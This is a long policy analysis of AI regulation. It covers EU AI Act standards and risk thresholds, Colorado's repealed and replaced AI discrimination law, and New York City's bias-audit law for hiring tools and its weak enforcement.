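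Under the draft, a company first identifies the legal requirements that apply to it and writes a strategy for meeting them. It then defines the stages of the AI system's life and sets up the procedures that Article 17 requires, including those for controlling changes. If an engineer at Firm B wanted to change how the hiring tool weighs work experience, for example, these procedures should determine who examines the change and which tests the team repeats. The company must also review its management system.

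The draft makes management responsible for all this. Managers set the quality policy and assign roles, responsibilities and authority, and a separate clause covers staff competence. If Firm B used these clauses to let a senior engineer stop a release, she would hold that power only as an employee, and the company could reassign it.

Harmonised standards are poorly suited to creating a stronger personal duty. The European Commission reviews them against a checklist under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the manufacturer's competence or resources. EN 18286 is an exception, presumably because Article 17 itself regulates the company's organisation. JTC 21 has produced a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, EN 18274, which Portail Qualité lists as published in 2026. The Commission has not cited it for the AI Act, so a provider gains no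 presumption of conformity by employing such an ethicist.

A company can follow a sound management process and still sell an unsafe product. Suppose the maker of the stroke tool requires it to find at least 80 percent of strokes. Trained staff test it on suitable scans, it finds 82 percent, and the responsible manager records the result and approves the release. The tool still misses 18 strokes in every 100. An auditor who examined only the management system would find nothing wrong, because everyone followed the procedure and the mistake was setting the required detection rate too low.

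The process still makes it more likely that someone will repeat the tests after a change, and it leaves records for investigators. But it is mainly evidence about the company. The presumption of conformity that comes with EN 18286 covers Article 17, so the provider must separately show that the tool meets the requirements on risk, data and accuracy. A safety case starts from the product, with a claim that this tool is acceptably safe in this hospital.

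The European Commission has already refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known international process standard for managing AI that appeared in 2023. Some companies had hoped to rely on it, but the Commission found that its concept of risk and overall objective differed fundamentally from those of the Act. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gets no presumption that it complies with Article 17.

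### Reasonable or as far as possible?

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft risk management standard sent to enquiry, "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It requires the provider to set objective criteria, apply them to the risk that remains from each hazard, and then judge the overall residual risk. Legislators did not set an acceptable level either, so under the draft the company that wants to sell the system decides it.

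One practical reason for this is the variety of systems the Act covers. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) add that EU standards bodies typically avoid hard value judgements, and that scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across different uses of AI.

The law could specify how hard a provider must try to reduce a risk even without setting a figure for acceptable risk. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares two versions of this requirement. The Commission's proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The European Parliament's amendments added a reasonableness standard, which allows a provider to weigh the benefit of a safety measure against its cost.

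Suppose the maker of the stroke tool could add a second model to check every scan. It would prevent one missed stroke in every 100,000 scans and cost five million euros a year. The measure is possible, so a strict reading of the Commission's proposal would require it. Under a reasonableness test, the company could argue that spending the same money on testing at twenty more hospitals would prevent more harm. If the second model cost only 5,000 euros a year, the reasonableness test would probably require it too.

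Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer reasonableness, and their best evidence comes from medical devices. EU device law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, but adds that this must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission's AI proposal omitted that qualification. In 2010 the Commission had objected to an international standard that let device makers consider whether further risk reduction was practicable. The revised European version excluded economic considerations.

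Companies still considered costs under the stricter rule. The group representing the bodies that certify devices reported that it was unclear when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to put their cost analysis in a separate document. An inspector reading the official risk file would then miss one of the reasons for a decision. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a reasonableness test would make these trade-offs visible.

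A strict rule still has advantages. A company that is allowed to argue that a fix costs too much also estimates that cost, and it has an incentive to overstate it. Cost-benefit analysis is also harder to defend when the harm is discrimination. Few people would accept that a hiring tool may disadvantage disabled applicants because correcting it would cost more than the wages they lose. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that a reasonableness standard can still give heavy weight to safety and rights, but how much weight to give them is a value judgement.

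The final Act did not settle the dispute. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, which sounds close to the Commission's proposal. But it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, and the remaining risk need only be acceptable. A lawyer could argue from the feasibility requirement that cost is irrelevant, or from these limits that it matters. Until a court rules, careful providers could interpret the article differently and accept different levels of risk.

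Fraser and Bello y Villarino are more concerned with who makes the judgement. They want regulators to give detailed guidance on it or take part in it, and they want people affected by AI systems to have a meaningful say. Who decides matters more under a reasonableness test than they perhaps allow. In a negligence case, a judge decides after the event whether the company's precautions were reasonable, but under the AI Act most providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves, and an authority may never examine their reasoning. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, but it is "informative", meaning it is guidance, not a requirement.

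### Equal accuracy, different harm

A company can unknowingly make a value judgement about risk by choosing how to measure accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 percent accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about the same.

They identify four choices that are both technical and ethical: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what score is good enough. In an invented example that illustrates these choices, three stroke tools read the same 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a stroke.

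| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes found | 90 | 60 | 96 |
| Strokes missed | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms among 900 other scans | 50 | 20 | 146 |
| Total errors | 60 | 60 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% | 85% |

Tools A and B have the same accuracy, but B misses four times as many strokes. B also raises fewer false alarms, which helps because each false alarm moves a patient ahead of others who may need help sooner, and radiologists who see too many may start to ignore them. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference between the tools because it counts every error equally.

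A hospital could instead decide that one missed stroke is as bad as *U* false alarms. The total harm is then 10*U* + 50 for tool A and 40*U* + 20 for tool B. These are equal only when *U* is 1, so A is better whenever a missed stroke is worse than a false alarm. Tool C's total is 4*U* + 146, so it is better than A when *U* is above 16, even though its accuracy is nine percentage points lower.

Nobody can determine the correct value of *U* from the scans, and doctors, patients and hospital managers might each choose a different one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using such a factor is itself ethically controversial, because it assumes one can weigh a patient's death against a health service's efficiency. But a data scientist who reports only accuracy has in effect set *U* to 1.

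Combining several measures doesn't remove the problem. The F1 score, a common choice, balances recall (the share of strokes that the tool finds) against precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). A scores 0.75, B 0.67 and C 0.56, so C ranks last even though it misses the fewest strokes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that providers report each measure separately, so an authority or a hospital can see which errors a tool makes.

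The choice of test scans can also change the ranking. Suppose another hospital has only 20 strokes in every 1,000 scans, and A and B miss strokes and raise false alarms at the same rates as before. Tool A would make about 56 errors, for an accuracy of 94.4 percent, and tool B about 30, for an accuracy of 97 percent. B would look better even though it still misses two in every five strokes.

Test data can also hide errors in smaller groups. Developers often select test cases so that the proportions of men and women, or of different ethnic groups, match those in the full dataset. If they match each characteristic separately, the test may still contain too few Black women to show how well the tool works for them. The Act requires providers to report accuracy for relevant groups, but someone has to decide which groups are relevant.

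The last choice is the pass mark. Tool A found 90 of 100 strokes, but with so few cases its true rate could plausibly lie between about 83 and 94 percent. The tool passes if the company requires a measured rate of at least 85 percent, but fails if the company requires the bottom of that range to reach 85. Both rules are statistically defensible, and the stricter one would delay the sale until the company had tested more scans.

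The Act makes some of these decisions visible by requiring providers to list their measures in the technical documentation and justify them. But neither the Act nor existing technical standards specify which measure suits which use, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standard on accuracy to focus on procedure. Providers would still make the difficult choices, which an authority could question later.

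### Who sits on the committee

Critics also object to how JTC 21 works. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

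The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and emphasised the Commission's duty to monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the principles of openness and transparency should also govern their drafting.

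The European Commission rejected that conclusion. In its view, a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished version, so the right of access doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their documents. On this reading, the public has no right to see a standard until it is too late to influence the text.

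On industry's influence, the Commission cited a March 2025 committee survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. That is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates, but the Commission gave no separate figure for consultants and said it held no official statistics of its own. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them. A count of experts also can't show who has time to write the drafts and attend every meeting.

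The Commission also defended a central role for industry, on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, AI providers could not take part. This is a reasonable argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their experts' affiliations secret.

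CEN and CENELEC replied that their internal rules restrict working documents to the organisations taking part, but that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They said the committee's website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers went beyond their usual practice. In their update, they also described participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions use EU funding to follow the committee's work. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

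The public enquiry is the strongest part of this defence, but the acceleration measures weaken it. If the bodies skip the formal vote, the committee may not act on public comments on a draft until the next version. Access to a draft can also cost money. DIN offered the German edition of the risk management draft from 173.40 euros.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparent procedures, and made several suggestions. The office publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency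 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The European Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an article from the technology policy group OpenForum Europe. Parliament and the member states could use the negotiations to require standards bodies to publish minutes and experts' affiliations.

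More open committees would let outsiders see who shaped the rules on testing and documentation, but not how many missed strokes a provider considers acceptable, because the draft standard leaves that decision to the provider. The provider will record its criteria in a risk management file, which authorities can demand but patients and job applicants will not normally see.

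## Colorado: a duty of care enacted and then repealed

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state AI law in the US to impose such a duty. The state repealed the law two years later, before it applied to anyone. Its replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced a decision about them, and to let them challenge the result.

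### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services.

The duty of care covered only algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. A hiring tool that rejected good applicants at random would not have breached the duty. The law would not have applied at all to the tool that sorts brain scans for suspected strokes if the federal Food and Drug Administration had cleared it.

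Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. Reasonable care, the standard in negligence law, means the precautions a careful company would take. The developer's duty covered only the uses it had intended or agreed to by contract.

The law also required developers to give deployers documents describing the system's training data and limits, how they had tested it for discrimination, and how people should monitor it. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

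Deployers needed a risk management programme that specified the "principles, processes, and personnel" they used to find and reduce discrimination. They also had to assess the impact of each system at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose and data, the measures used to evaluate it, any foreseeable discrimination and the steps taken against it. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments if they met several conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

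A deployer had to notify people before using a high-risk system to make a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

The law did not require an outsider to approve or audit a system, whereas New York City requires outside audits of some hiring tools. The attorney general could demand a company's documents and was the only one who could enforce the law. The law placed no duties on individuals. A deployer had to record which staff handled the risk of discrimination, but it could choose anyone.

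### How a risk framework helped a company's defence

Colorado gave legal weight to two documents on managing AI risk: a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the European Commission refused to accept for the AI Act.

A deployer's risk programme had to be reasonable given one of these documents or an equivalent, the company's size, and the systems it used. A deployer that met this requirement and its other duties was presumed to have used reasonable care. The attorney general could still win by proving that the company had been careless despite its programme and assessments.

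The frameworks also gave a company a defence after it had broken the law, if it had found and corrected the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with both documents or an equivalent framework. The company had to prove each of these conditions. A lender with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have had no such defence if the attorney general had discovered the discrimination first.

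This arrangement rewarded companies for looking for faults in their own systems. But like the EU's quality management standard, it dealt more with a company's process than with its results. The law set no limit on how far rejection rates could differ between groups.

### Repeal before the start date

Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 with stated reservations. Within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor announced that they wanted to revise it. In August 2025 Weiser called the law "really problematic", and lawmakers met in a special session but only moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which collects these officials' statements. StateScoop reports that the delay was meant to allow time to revise the law.

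xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed that complaint in federal court on 9 April 2026. It argued that the law violated free speech by forcing the company to make its model, Grok, conform to the state's views. It also argued that the law regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection because it allowed companies to use AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

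The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It objected to the diversity exception and to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone disadvantages one group. The same day, both parties and Weiser asked the court to pause the case, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

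The court had not ruled on any of the constitutional arguments when Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The lawsuit added pressure, but Polis had wanted changes for two years and had published his own framework in March.

### What the 2026 law dropped and kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces "high-risk" systems with automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision.

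| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developer and deployer | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Deployer | Dropped |
| Impact assessments | Deployer, at least yearly | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Both, within 90 days | Dropped |
| Documents for the deployer | Data, limits, uses and tests for discrimination | Data, known limits, uses and instructions |
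| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons and the system's part | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The new test for coverage is narrower. Under the old law, a score was covered if it helped with a decision and could have altered the outcome. Now it must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. But the new law has no exemption for small organisations, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. It also applies to nonprofits.

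The 2026 law describes human review in more detail than its predecessor. The deployer must designate a trained person who considers the primary evidence, does not default to the system's output and can override the decision. This reviewer examines one person's case after a rejection, but the law does not require anyone to judge whether the system was fit to use.

### A rejected loan applicant

Suppose Ana applies to an online lender that uses a scoring tool from a software company. This example uses a lender that is not a bank because the 2024 law exempted banks whose regulators already imposed equivalent rules. The tool gives Ana a low score for two reasons. Her file contains a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name. The tool also marks down gaps in employment, which penalises women who have taken parental leave even though they repay just as reliably. Among 1,000 women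 and 1,000 men who would all have repaid, it rejects 140 women and 80 men. Assume a court would find this difference unlawful.

Under the 2024 law, both companies had to take reasonable care to prevent the second error before Ana applied. The software company had to document how it had tested for discrimination, and the lender had to analyse the risk in its impact assessment. Comparing rejection rates for men and women would probably have exposed the problem. If neither company had made that comparison, the attorney general could have argued that both were careless. The duty did not cover the missed payment, because mixing up names is not discrimination. For that error, Ana had the right to correct her data and appeal.

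Under the 2026 law, within 30 days the lender must explain the rejection and the tool's role in it, and tell Ana how to exercise her rights. On request, she can learn the tool's name, its developer and the types and sources of data it used, as far as the software company has supplied this information. The lender can use the notice that federal credit law already requires if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

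These rights could work well against the first error, because Ana can trace the missed payment, have it corrected and ask a person to reconsider. They help much less with the second, because she sees only her own result and cannot demand a correction to the score itself. A reviewer might notice the employment gap and approve her loan, but the law would not require the reviewer to check whether other women had lost out in the same way.

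If the pattern were discovered, Ana might be able to sue under the state's existing discrimination laws. Under the 2026 law, both developers and deployers can be liable in such cases, and courts must divide fault between them. If a court awarded $40,000 and found the software company 75 percent at fault, the company would owe $30,000 and the lender $10,000. The software company is liable only to the extent that the lender used the tool as intended or agreed. If the lender had scored loans with a tool sold for another purpose, the lender alone would be liable for that use.

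Companies cannot use contracts to undo this division, though they can still insure themselves. The law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts, so the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their agreements immediately.

### Preventing harm or disclosing it

xAI complained that the 2024 law did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined both at some length. A better objection is that a company could not know in advance how much testing would count as reasonable. Courts usually clarify such standards case by case, but only the attorney general could bring cases under this law, so clarity might have come slowly. He could have issued rules to speed it up.

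The burden would have been hardest to predict for general-purpose models. xAI argued that Grok was high-risk because recruiters can use it to screen CVs and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. No developer could test every such use. But the law limited the duty to intended and contracted uses, which would have narrowed it considerably, and xAI gave that limit little weight when it described the burden in its complaint.

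Cost is a fair concern too, because every deployer above the size limit would have paid for programmes and yearly assessments, including those whose systems harmed nobody. Polis also warned that different rules in each state could hamper innovation.

Supporters of the 2024 law valued the rights it gave people as well as its preventive duties. When it passed, Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* quoted the organization's policy analyst Grace Gedye, who welcomed the rights to an explanation, correction and appeal. Most of these rights survive in some form, but the repeal removed the obligation to search for patterns across many applicants, which only the companies have the data to do.

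Companies may still run such tests, and the risk of a discrimination suit gives them a reason to, but a test that finds discrimination also creates evidence a claimant could use. The 2024 law offset this deterrent by counting testing in a company's favour when the attorney general sued. The new law instead usually gives a company 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies it, a provision that expires in 2030.

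There is no record of how either approach works in practice. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on the chances given to correct violations, but those figures will not include discrimination that nobody detected.

### The rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. His office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Byte Back reports that the draft extended duties to "midstream" developers and set standards for when a system materially influences a decision.

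A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw notes that this policy does not bind later decisions. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

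xAI's lawsuit was still continuing in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case could delay the new law's start. EPIC considers that some or all of the claims may now be moot, because the legislature removed many of the provisions that xAI had challenged.

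## New York City: an audit law without an audit profession

Unlike Colorado, New York City requires an independent audit, but only for bias in certain hiring and promotion tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed the measure, Local Law 144, in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Neither the law nor the city's rules require the auditor to have a licence or any training.

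### What an employer must do

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

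These duties fall on the employer even if another company built the tool. When Firm B sells a hiring tool to Employer C, the EU Act will require B to assess it before sale, whereas in New York C must obtain the audit. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) attributes the decision to put the duties on employers mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, because vendors are often based elsewhere. The auditor may need B's data, which C has to persuade B to supply.

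The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### The impact ratio

The audit compares how a tool treats different groups. If the tool decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

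Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs, and the tool selects 120 of the women and 200 of the men. The selection rates are 12 percent and 20 percent, so the impact ratio for women is:

0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6

Women therefore advance at 60 percent of the men's rate. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The law doesn't require a comparison by age or disability.

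US employers often judge such figures by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example would need to select 160 women to reach that level. An employer may be able to justify a ratio below 0.8, and a higher ratio does not rule out unlawful discrimination.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's rules include a model audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. That figure comes from comparing 12 women with 16 Hispanic men, so chance could explain much of the gap. The rules don't require the auditor to report a margin of error.

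For tools that produce scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide large differences near the top. Suppose 480 of 1,000 women and 520 of 1,000 men score above the median. The published audit would show a ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, 60 women and 140 men, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.43.

The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool chooses suitable people. A program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large sample, though it would be useless to the employer. The law doesn't require auditors to test whether a tool is valid or safe, or to look for failures that affect every group, such as an inability to read CVs in an unusual format.

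### Who can be an auditor

The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a significant financial interest in either. The employer can still pay the auditor, much as manufacturers pay product certifiers.

The rules set no standard of competence for auditors, who need no degree, examination or experience. No professional body can bar a careless auditor from doing further audits. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

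Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Their backgrounds included social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. Some conducted audits, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor could also give advice, and two rejected the title "auditor" for their own work. Some employers had another department do their early audits, although the final rules bar an employer's own staff from doing them.

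Access to data was a common problem. Some interviewees said that confidentiality agreements kept data from them. One described vendors as among the biggest obstacles to compliance, and also said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another auditor described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

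The interviews show that people with very different ideas of an auditor's job could all sell audits under the same law. They can't be used to estimate how common these practices are, because the researchers sent 42 invitations and not every firm with a published audit took part.

### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the required information. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

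| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

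The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

For example, the law covers a tool if an employer bases 40 percent of its decision on the tool's score, 30 percent on a written test and 30 percent on a recruiter's rating. A second employer might buy the same tool but weight the three criteria at 33, 34 and 33 percent. That employer needs no audit if it never uses the score to overrule the other two, even though the tool may disadvantage the same people. Outsiders can't see these weights, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

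Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

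Some employers may have had an audit and kept it private. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors in the interview study had clients that paid for a required audit and then declined to publish it. As in Colorado, a bad test result could help a claimant in court, and losing a discrimination case could cost far more than the fine.

### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the published audits, and only nine were below 0.8. That might mean the tools were fair, but employers with good results also had more reason to publish.

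A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), gives a less favourable picture. It covers all 116 audits the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 53 percent of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies' results are compatible, because a single audit can report more than 20 ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted. The later study also covers another year of audits.

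Missing data makes the ratios hard to trust. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 180 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Suppose also that another 200 applicants do not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 180 out of 1,200, or 15 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 200 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to about 1.58.

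Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

The rules also let auditors use test data when an employer has too few real results. Only 16 percent of the reports relied on test data, but at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores would tend to produce similar results for every group, whatever the tool did.

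An audit based on real results can combine an employer's data with that of other companies using the same tool, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on data from others. Reports published by JetBlue, Pfizer and several other employers appeared to contain some of the same results. This may have been lawful, but an applicant to one of these companies could not tell how the tool performed there.

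### A weak check by the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

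The Comptroller also checked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had published the results. These companies had all published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none, but it suggests that department staff struggled to recognise a poor audit. They had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

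The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, report that the department promised better complaint handling, stronger reviews and more use of technical experts. The department declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had thought the law did not allow it to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law did.

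The city has since become more willing to enforce its consumer and labour laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. In October the City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

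More inspectors could catch employers that publish nothing or use a two-year-old audit. Detecting a poor audit that includes every required figure would be harder, because the city has no professional standard for judging the auditor's work.

### What financial auditors have

Investors also rely on outsiders whom the audited company pays, but US law surrounds financial auditors with controls that New York's bias auditors lack.

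| | Auditors of US listed companies | Bias auditors in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | State accounting licence for the person in charge | None required |
| Method | Detailed auditing standards | A formula for the ratios, with much of the evidence left to the auditor |
| Other work for the client | Certain services banned | No specific ban on giving advice |
| Oversight | A national board inspects firms and can discipline them | No equivalent body |

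The national board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act also restricts the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues contrasted this restriction with practice in New York, where auditors may also offer training, software or legal advice to the clients they audit. Some interviewees thought working closely with clients improved the audit because it led clients to keep better data.

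An accountant who signs off accounts she knows to be false can lose her licence, which gives her a reason to refuse and an argument to use with her client. A bias auditor who accepts invented data may lose some customers if anyone finds out. Local Law 144 penalises the employer for using a tool without a proper audit but places no separate duty on the auditor.

Financial auditing is an imperfect model. The energy company Enron had licensed auditors when it collapsed in 2001, and that failure was one reason Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Financial auditors also work with accounting rules that companies and investors have developed over many decades, while there is no comparable agreement on what makes a hiring tool fair.

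### Should AI auditors be accredited?

Groves and colleagues recommend national standards of practice for algorithm auditors and suggest an oversight body modelled on the accounting board. They argue that without accredited auditors, even honest auditors will work inconsistently and nobody will be able to learn from their mistakes. An accrediting body could require training in statistics and employment law, inspect a sample of audits each year and expel auditors who invent data.

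Accreditation might also help auditors get access to vendors' data. A vendor may hesitate to give confidential data to a consultancy it has never heard of, but it would have less reason to refuse an auditor whose professional body enforced confidentiality rules, particularly if the law required vendors to cooperate.

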